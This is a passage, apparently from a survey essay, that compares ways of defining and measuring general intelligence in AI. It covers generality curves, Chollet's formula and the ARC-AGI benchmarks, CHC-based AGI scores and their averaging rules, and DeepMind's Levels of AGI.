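| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers | 419 classifying programs | Similarity to other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Atari games | 23 AI systems, a human reference | Ranking of the players' results | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the orangutans' results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
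| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference distribution of results | 0.91 | 0.14 |

On the letter series from Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, two programs that look for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people tested. They solved some difficult series that follow such a pattern and missed easy ones that don't.

In the mazes, people had to find the route that collected the most yellow dots. About 13 per cent of them had negative generality, meaning that they did relatively badly on the easy mazes. Factor analysis, the method behind the g factor, found little general ability in these results, since no factor explained more than about an eighth of the variation. Yet some individuals were highly general, which cannot be seen from a statistic about the whole group.

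The rats had to pick out a new odour among those they had already smelled. Researchers often score this test by counting the correct choices before the first mistake, on the assumption that a rat performs perfectly until its memory is full. The rats' low generality counts against that assumption, because their performance declined gently, with no sharp limit.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude, from mixed evidence, that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. In one comparison, people and Q-learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. Humans led in object recognition, but the researchers caution that the test's narrow range of difficulties may have produced its very high correlation between generality and capability.

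They also tested whether generality falls as capability rises, as it might if Spearman's suggestion that g shows less strongly in abler groups had a parallel in individuals. They found a clear fall only among the iris classifiers. This is some evidence that breadth and level of performance need not trade off, but it is weaker than one would expect from the number of tests. Five of the eight tests in the table contain a single kind of task, so being general there means being consistent across mazes or across flowers, rather than good at both. Only the Atari games and the two primate tests compare performance across different kinds of task.

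### The choice of difficulty

Ordering tasks by difficulty avoids the need to divide them into contexts, but someone still has to define difficulty, and that definition can change which program counts as the most capable or the most general. The researchers compared two definitions using the same answers from programs that had each sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. When they rated a flower as difficult if its ten closest neighbours mostly belonged to other species, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a type of decision tree. When they rated difficulty by how many yes-or-no conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, the most capable program was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine.

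Two measures of difficulty can rank tasks in the same order and still disagree about generality. Suppose one program solves everything up to difficulty 1, half the tasks between 1 and 2, and nothing harder. A second program solves everything up to difficulty 4, half the tasks between 4 and 5, and nothing harder. The two are equally general because their bands of partial success are equally wide. If a new measure doubles the width of the lower band and leaves the width of the upper band unchanged, the first program's generality halves and the second's stays the same. Only a perfectly general agent is unaffected by such stretching, because it has no band of partial success.

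Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of difficulty measure now matters a lot. They recommend an intrinsic measure, one that depends on the task itself, such as the number of items to remember or the resources a solution needs. An extrinsic measure, such as the share of other agents that fail, depends on which agents are in the pool. Adding hundreds of copies of a strange specialist would make all the other agents look like the exceptions. They also want tests to range from trivial to practically impossible, so that every agent's curve starts at complete success and ends at complete failure. For the letter series, they used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that accounts for running time, and it predicted well which series people would find hard. They hope that a universal measure of difficulty may one day cover all tasks.

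This answers the worry about other agents' results but not the one about competing intrinsic measures, since both iris measures were intrinsic. In several of their analyses, including those of the Atari games and the orangutans, they had to use extrinsic difficulty instead. A universal measure would settle the matter, but they offer it only as a possibility for future research. Goertzel has less to defend because he defines breadth relative to a chosen set of weights. Under his definition, anyone who disputes an agent's breadth has to dispute the description of its world.

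### Curves for language models

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues remarked in 2021 that large language models were reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which is a kind of generality by their definition. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should evaluate language models by their generality instead of trying to measure intelligence. They point out that two models with the same average score may differ greatly if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no generality scores for actual models.

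They also change the formula, although they present it as following the 2021 paper. Their spread measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, whereas the original measures how far they depart from being packed at the easy end. As a result, the new formula doesn't separate breadth from capability. It gives an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 a spread of 3.23 and one that solves everything up to 2 a spread of 0.82, so the weaker agent counts as more general. An agent that solves everything between 8 and 10 and nothing easier also has a spread of 0.82, so the formula doesn't distinguish a specialist in hard problems from a beginner. The original formula gives the first two agents a spread of 0 and the third a spread of 5.66.

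The largest application of such curves to language models is *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote. It tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. It replaced the single difficulty scale with 18 scales, covering demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the social sciences. GPT-4o rated every question on each scale using written rubrics, and its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of human raters. A model's ability on a scale is the area under its curve, as in the 2021 definition of capability. Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities, with no overall score for generality.

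These scales partly answer the objection about difficulty. The ratings don't depend on which models take the test, and a rough rule makes the levels comparable between scales. About one person in 100 should be able to answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. On kinds of task the program had not seen, it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong about 81 per cent of the time. A measure that can predict results this well is not arbitrary, though the rule ties it to what people find hard. The questions were all in text and few were very difficult, which limits what the scales can show about stronger models.

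The curves fell steeply on the attention scale, so a question's level was a good guide to whether a model would succeed, but they were flatter on the scale for knowledge of the social sciences. Zhou and colleagues fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each set of results. This suits an estimate of ability, but it can hide the irregularities that the 2021 metric was designed to detect, such as a model failing easy questions while passing harder ones.

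*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer models differ from older ones in the shape of their curves or only in level, without using the 2021 metric. It starts from the Rasch model, a standard tool of test design in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. If this model holds, every language model's curve has the same shape, shifted along the difficulty scale, so language models differ in capability and hardly at all in generality. On software and reasoning tasks graded by how long they take people, a rise in a single ability accounted for most of the apparent shift of progress towards harder tasks.

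Meng and colleagues still found a smaller change of shape when they compared 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard in advance. Models released after September 2024 solved about 25 per cent of the hard problems, compared with the roughly 18 per cent predicted from their results on the easier ones. The researchers confine this finding to competitive programming. It shows that a single score can leave out part of how a model improves even within one subject, but not whether the newer models have become broader across subjects.

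## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A curve of successes at each level of difficulty shows what an agent can do, but not how it acquired the ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes intelligence depend on how the ability was acquired. He argues that no amount of skill, at any number of tasks, shows that a system is intelligent, because its developers may have supplied the skill.

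### How developers buy skill

Developers can build knowledge into a program. If an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, the intelligence is the engineer's, and Chollet credits the program with no more intelligence than the paper on which someone has written a proof. Developers can also add data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and answers a new situation with the response stored for the most similar one. Since a game can generate unlimited data, a large enough table will master it, but the table never gets better at handling situations unlike those it stores.

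OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs like Deep Blue. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would also help with many other tasks. Deep Blue could play well without such abilities because its engineers had designed it to play chess.

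Testing a system on more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because developers who know the list can prepare the system for each task. An agent prepared this way for a hundred tasks would be broad by Goertzel's entropy measure even if it could never learn another. Chollet therefore wants to count success only on tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. He separates the learner from the program that the learner produces. During training, the learner meets situations from a task, gets feedback on its responses and keeps revising a program for that task. Then the program is on its own. It faces new situations without further help from the learner,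 and its average score is its skill. The intelligence belongs to the learner. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = Avg [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)], averaged over the tasks in the scope and summed over training histories C

The scope is the set of tasks used to assess the learner. For each task, θ is the threshold of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the assessor places on solving it. A training history C is one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only histories that bring the learner to the threshold, so a learner that reaches it half the time loses half the credit.

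Chollet defines the other three terms using Kolmogorov complexity. Each is measured relative to the shortest program that reaches the threshold, here called the solution. Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the learner's initial state already supplies. Experience, E, is the relevant information that training supplies, divided by the length of the solution. Repeated information keeps counting until the learner has absorbed it, so a learner that needs more repetition accumulates more experience.

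Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing given the initial learner and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line: −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". A very short program that fits both is "true if greater than zero". If a new point at −0.1 turns out to be true, that program gets it wrong. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for the future takes information that a perfect summary of the past would leave out.

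Chollet differs here from Legg and Hutter, whose weights favour agents that choose the simplest explanation. In his formula, if the simplest program that fits the training data also passes the evaluation, the generalization difficulty (GD) is zero and the task contributes nothing. A learner would therefore earn no credit for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

In a worked example, the solution to a task is 100 bits long and ω × θ is 1. Two learners start with 20 of the bits. Ten training examples contain the other 80, eight bits each, but the shortest program that fits the examples leaves out 40 bits of the solution, so GD is 0.4. The quick learner absorbs all 80 bits in one pass. The slow one absorbs two bits from each example on each pass, so it needs four passes. Each example contains 8 bits that the slow learner has not yet absorbed on the first pass, then 6, 4 and 2 on the later ones, which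 makes 20 bits per example and 200 in all. A third system starts with the complete solution.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner, one pass | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner, four passes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Program with the solution built in | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three end with the same skill, so a measure of performance would rank them equally, or put the third first because it needs no training. Chollet accepts that his measure is unrelated to how useful a system already is.

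Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet also considers it impractical to fully measure what a system knows at the start. To compare real systems, he recommends choosing ones with similar prior knowledge, setting a skill level that all of them can reach, and seeing which reaches it with the least experience.

### Why the scope is human

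The formula works for any scope, including a narrow one, so breadth depends on which tasks the assessor includes. Chollet includes tasks within human experience because, he argues, human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, as physical fitness is. If researchers tested people at running, swimming and throwing, the results would correlate and a physical g factor would emerge, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Similarly, the g factor from mental tests is not evidence of unlimited range, because their designers include only tasks that people can do.

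The human mind is limited in the same way. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a plane, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest point. They are also very good at packing two-dimensional shapes together, less good with three-dimensional ones, and effectively unable to handle four dimensions. Chollet thinks evolution selected for adaptability, so human abilities extend surprisingly far beyond the problems that shaped them, but not to most conceivable tasks.

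Chollet rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted and writes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". His examples show that people are not universal problem-solvers. It may follow that anyone who measures intelligence has to choose a scope, which is as far as Goertzel went, but the examples don't quite establish that the scope must be human. Chollet's argument for a human scope is practical, since he thinks human tasks are the only ones that researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He allows that machines may one day have a wider scope or learn more efficiently than people. The 2026 proposal for superhuman adaptable intelligence keeps his emphasis on fast learning but drops the human scope.

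### Adaptation with limited resources

Chollet's formula penalizes a learner for the information it uses but not for computing time or energy. He mentions both as further kinds of efficiency that others might add, along with the risks a learner runs while gaining experience.

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition appeared in Legg and Hutter's 2007 collection, and Wang defended it again in 2019. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that adaptation in Wang's sense refers more to effort than to outcome. A system that makes the fullest use of what it has is intelligent even if it fails. AIXI would not qualify, however much reward it collected, because it has unlimited computation.

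Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, likewise treats intelligence as adaptation, and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. He distinguishes three ways to make a system behave more intelligently: giving it more resources, having it prefer whatever is simplest in form, and having it prefer the weakest constraints on what it does. He calls this last preference Bennett's Razor, in contrast to Ockham's. For example, a learner that has seen a vending machine take 10p and 20p coins could conclude that the machine takes only those two, or that it takes any coin. "Any coin" is the weaker constraint, and it gives the learner something to try when all it has is a 50p piece. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, whereas how much it rules out depends on what it does. Like Chollet, Bennett distinguishes being ready for new situations from summarising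 old ones briefly.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) is more explicit about physical limits. It defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction and control across a range of environments. It also states that intelligence "is never abstracted away from finite energy, time, memory, or dissipation". Under this definition, a large table is not intelligent just because it contains many entries.

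Legg and Hutter reply to all such definitions that a limit on resources is "either superfluous, or wrong", because either every real agent is already subject to it or a more powerful computer could remove it. This argument is effective against including a fixed limit on computation in a definition, but less so against measuring efficiency. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity, while for Wang it is close to what the word "intelligence" means.

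The reply doesn't address Chollet's central claim, because he counts information rather than computation. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours agents that need fewer observations, but unlike his, it doesn't penalise prior knowledge.

### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with the definition. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to construct the second, including choosing its size. Only an exact answer counts, and the test-taker gets three attempts.

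The design follows the terms of the formula. Chollet limited each task to its few demonstrations to control experience. To control priors, he assumed only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that humans seem to be born with, so the tasks use no words or learned symbols such as arrows. He gave every task its own rule and kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks secret to require generalisation. The score is just the share of tasks solved and isn't calculated from the formula.

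Chollet expected an ordinary person to solve most of the tasks without practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that now runs the tests, records that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the secret tasks and between them solved every one. Language models did badly for years. Chollet's announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduces, gives scores of 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. A version of the test that penalized computation would have shown a smaller advance.

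ARC-AGI-2 also uses grid tasks. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had solved. The human score of 100 per cent is therefore a panel's combined score, and a typical individual would score lower. The best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits computing power, scored 24 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25 per cent.

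### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by experimenting. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people who played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This standard is slightly demanding because it leaves out players who gave up. A system scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Of the three versions of ARC-AGI, this one comes closest to measuring experience as Chollet defines it, because it counts the actions a system needs for exploring, and those actions are part of its experience.

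The first scores, from the spring, were 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, ARC Prize listed 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and, two weeks later, 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning effort, including none, whereas its scores with the standard setup ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. Much of what had looked like slow learning was evidently due to poor memory. People remember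 their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with the human baseline, although ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should not need it.

Newer models show the same gap. The table combines the September scores with those Faisal reported from ARC Prize's 4 December release.

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
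| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 81.2 per cent, with the standard setup. On the older puzzles, ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

Astra learns more efficiently than people by Chollet's measure of experience, but far less efficiently by any measure that includes energy. In one run with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost almost $19,000. Even if it had covered all 135 games, that would be about $139 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a paid participant attempted. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

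### What one kind of puzzle can show about breadth

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Its stated reason is that, unlike the real world, the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and fixed goals.

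Narrow systems can also do fairly well on the puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, though only 7 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score is far above GPT-4o's 5 per cent, even though it works only on coloured grids and cannot read language or play games. Faisal mentions another small model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

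Developers can engineer part of a score here too, because the individual tasks are secret but the format is not, and teams have had years to study it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The entry runs an open language model inside software that has it test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of action and save the rules it confirms. Frieder credits many complementary design choices rather than any single component. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised existing, unmodified models to about 99 per cent on the public games, using software that made the models write each game's rules as a program and check it against what happened. On Chollet's account, some of the know-how in such software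 is the engineers' prior knowledge.

The same difficulty affects the leading language models. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on AI systems whose prior knowledge goes well beyond what humans are born with, and models trained on enormous quantities of text have such knowledge. Their action counts measure how much experience they need within a game, but the score has no term for their prior knowledge, so Astra's result is not a value of Chollet's formula.

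A low score is not conclusive either, because it can depend on how the model is run. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which might suggest that its ability did not carry over to the new format. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that this model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Two settings, one to retain its reasoning and one to condense long histories, tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score.

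The results are good evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, since each game has its own rules and the player isn't told them. They are evidence of breadth only if success at the games is linked to success at other kinds of task. Chollet made such a link a condition of a good test, and wanted researchers to establish it statistically by comparing test scores with results on a range of real-world tasks. ARC Prize's report on Astra gives action counts, costs and examples of the model's notes, but no such comparison.

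## Definitions that take the range of human abilities as the standard

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. They use people as the standard because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They list human mental abilities and test an AI system on each, which measures breadth directly. Success at one kind of puzzle is only indirect evidence of it.

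### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of abilities

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is a detailed version of the hierarchy with g at the top. Broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, come below g, and more than 80 narrow ones, such as scanning a complicated picture quickly, come below those. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

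Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory and is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has listed 16 broad abilities. They include smell, touch and bodily movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They group the rest into ten domains, each worth a tenth of the total score. The table shows a typical task from each domain and the points they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

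| Domain (10 points each) | Typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
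| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

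Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. Many of the tasks have a pass mark. To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score above 85 per cent on a test of everyday physical reasoning and above 80 per cent on questions about ordinary morality, without searching the web. It can earn the two points for science by getting the top grade in any two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. It can earn the three points for writing with an essay that would score four out of six in the entrance exam for American graduate schools. Because developers may have trained a system on the questions, graders should also try rephrased versions.

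GPT-5's zero for memory storage means it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Both models could list ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 also failed a classic psychological test in which the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" and the test-taker has to work out the rule for sorting a pack of cards.

Users often work around such gaps. A model that stores nothing can reread a very long text at every step, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of breadth. They would probably say the same of the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by preserving the model's earlier reasoning. Someone who judges a system only by its results has less reason to object, since people also rely on notes and reference books.

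Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 100 per cent as equivalent to a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is a higher standard than an average graduate would meet. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks for mental abilities and no body would score 50 per cent under this rule, compared with 100 per cent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

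Aguilera Briones acknowledges that this approach draws on a century of test construction, but points out that evidence gathered from people cannot show that the same questions measure the same ability in a machine. The theory describes how abilities vary among humans, so a program that passes a test of induction, for example, may lack the wider ability that the test indicates in a person.

### How an average can hide a missing ability

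Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent with no long-term memory storage, and they say it would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but this analogy fits badly with adding up ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for absence in another. He replaces it with a family of averages known as generalised means:

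M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s terms are a system's scores in n domains, and p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies four of these rules to three imaginary systems, each with scores in two domains.

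| Scores in the two domains | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second system's geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 10, or 30. All three systems have the same ordinary average, but the balanced one ranks first under every other rule.

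Fourati's own measure averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score on it falls from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent to 24. The 58 is one point more than GPT-5's total in the table of domains. Hendrycks and colleagues' amnesiac system, with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth, would fall from 90 per cent to below 40.

These stricter averages are very sensitive to zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its ten scores is zero. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and a number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54, making a slight improvement in one ability look like most of the progress towards AGI.

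The results also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 earned 70 per cent of the points for on-the-spot reasoning. Fourati's geometric mean of the five narrower skills within that domain is only 19 per cent, or 5 per cent with equal weights, mainly because GPT-5 failed at card sorting. Both figures seem too low for a system that earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs.

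Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is more realistic than 58 because GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved can't be compared directly with an average over ten abilities. His better argument is that human abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory, for example, impairs reasoning and learning. If the same is true of a machine, a gap in one domain will limit it in others, even if its average is high.

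*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a weakest-ability rule instead of an average. A system's score for a family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, is its worst result on any set of tests for that family, and the system reaches a given level only if its score for every family passes a threshold. Fourati considers a pure minimum impractical because progress outside the weakest domain doesn't change the score. Thresholds avoid part of that problem because a system only needs to be good enough in each family, but someone has to decide where to set them.

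### Levels of performance and degrees of generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) had already proposed separating breadth from depth in *Position*, which sets out the "Levels of AGI", a grid of performance and generality. A system starts at "Emerging" if it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow column, for systems built for a clearly defined set of tasks, and a general column, for systems that can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

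*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid. The narrow column lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso systems, and the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly as an Expert system. The general column has no systems at the Expert or Virtuoso levels. It lists ChatGPT as only an "Emerging AGI" because its abilities are broad but inconsistent.

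The principles behind the grid, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, include judging a system by its capabilities rather than its internal processes and treating AGI as a series of stages rather than a single endpoint. "Competent AGI" is a high standard because it requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most tasks. If "skilled" means trained in the task at hand, hardly any individual would meet this standard, since people train for only a few occupations.

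The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is, and they replace the two columns with five degrees:

| Degree | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones |
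| G.2 | A set of similar tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Several domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in all domains |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3, although AlphaGo played Go far better than ChatGPT-3.5 did any task. Their scale is useful for separating a chatbot from a system that can play any board game. The older grid would put these two in the same column only if both counted as narrow. The scale is less exact at the top, because whether a system has mastered most domains depends on how we divide human thought into domains, and they give no list.

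### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Proposals that use a human standard differ over which humans to use. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's definition, which appears in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Morris and Shane Legg are also co-authors of this Google DeepMind paper. In 2007, Legg had wanted a measure of intelligence that did not refer to humans at all.

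Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier tests, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for not covering the whole of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several basic faculties. Speed accounts for a tenth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Burnell and colleagues do not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want evaluators to measure it.

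Burnell and colleagues propose giving the AI system and the human sample the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. For each faculty, the evaluator then calculates the percentage of people the system outperformed. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, which are not averaged, so a high score in one faculty cannot hide a low score in another. They hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

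Describing a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample understates the achievement. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in every one. Because they are related, the real share would be larger, but still well below half. A system could therefore fall short of this profile and still be as broad as most people.

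The paper profiles only imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are too patchy to profile real ones, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also expect AI systems to develop abilities that people lack. Some can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, but a profile of human abilities would not include this.

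### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition still compares systems with people, but only on work that has economic value, including physical work. Remembering a story or recognising a tune matters only if a paid job requires it. Because the definition requires outperforming people at only "most" of this work, a system that did so at work worth 60 per cent of the total would qualify even if it were useless at the rest. The same system would fail under a weakest-ability rule.

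Like Gubrud's 1997 definition, this one depends on whether machines can replace people at work. It suits economists and governments who need to anticipate the effects of automation, but it reveals little about how a system learns or reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the two ideas and call systems that make human labour obsolete "Replacement AI". They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit for AGI, and object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since become less exact. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

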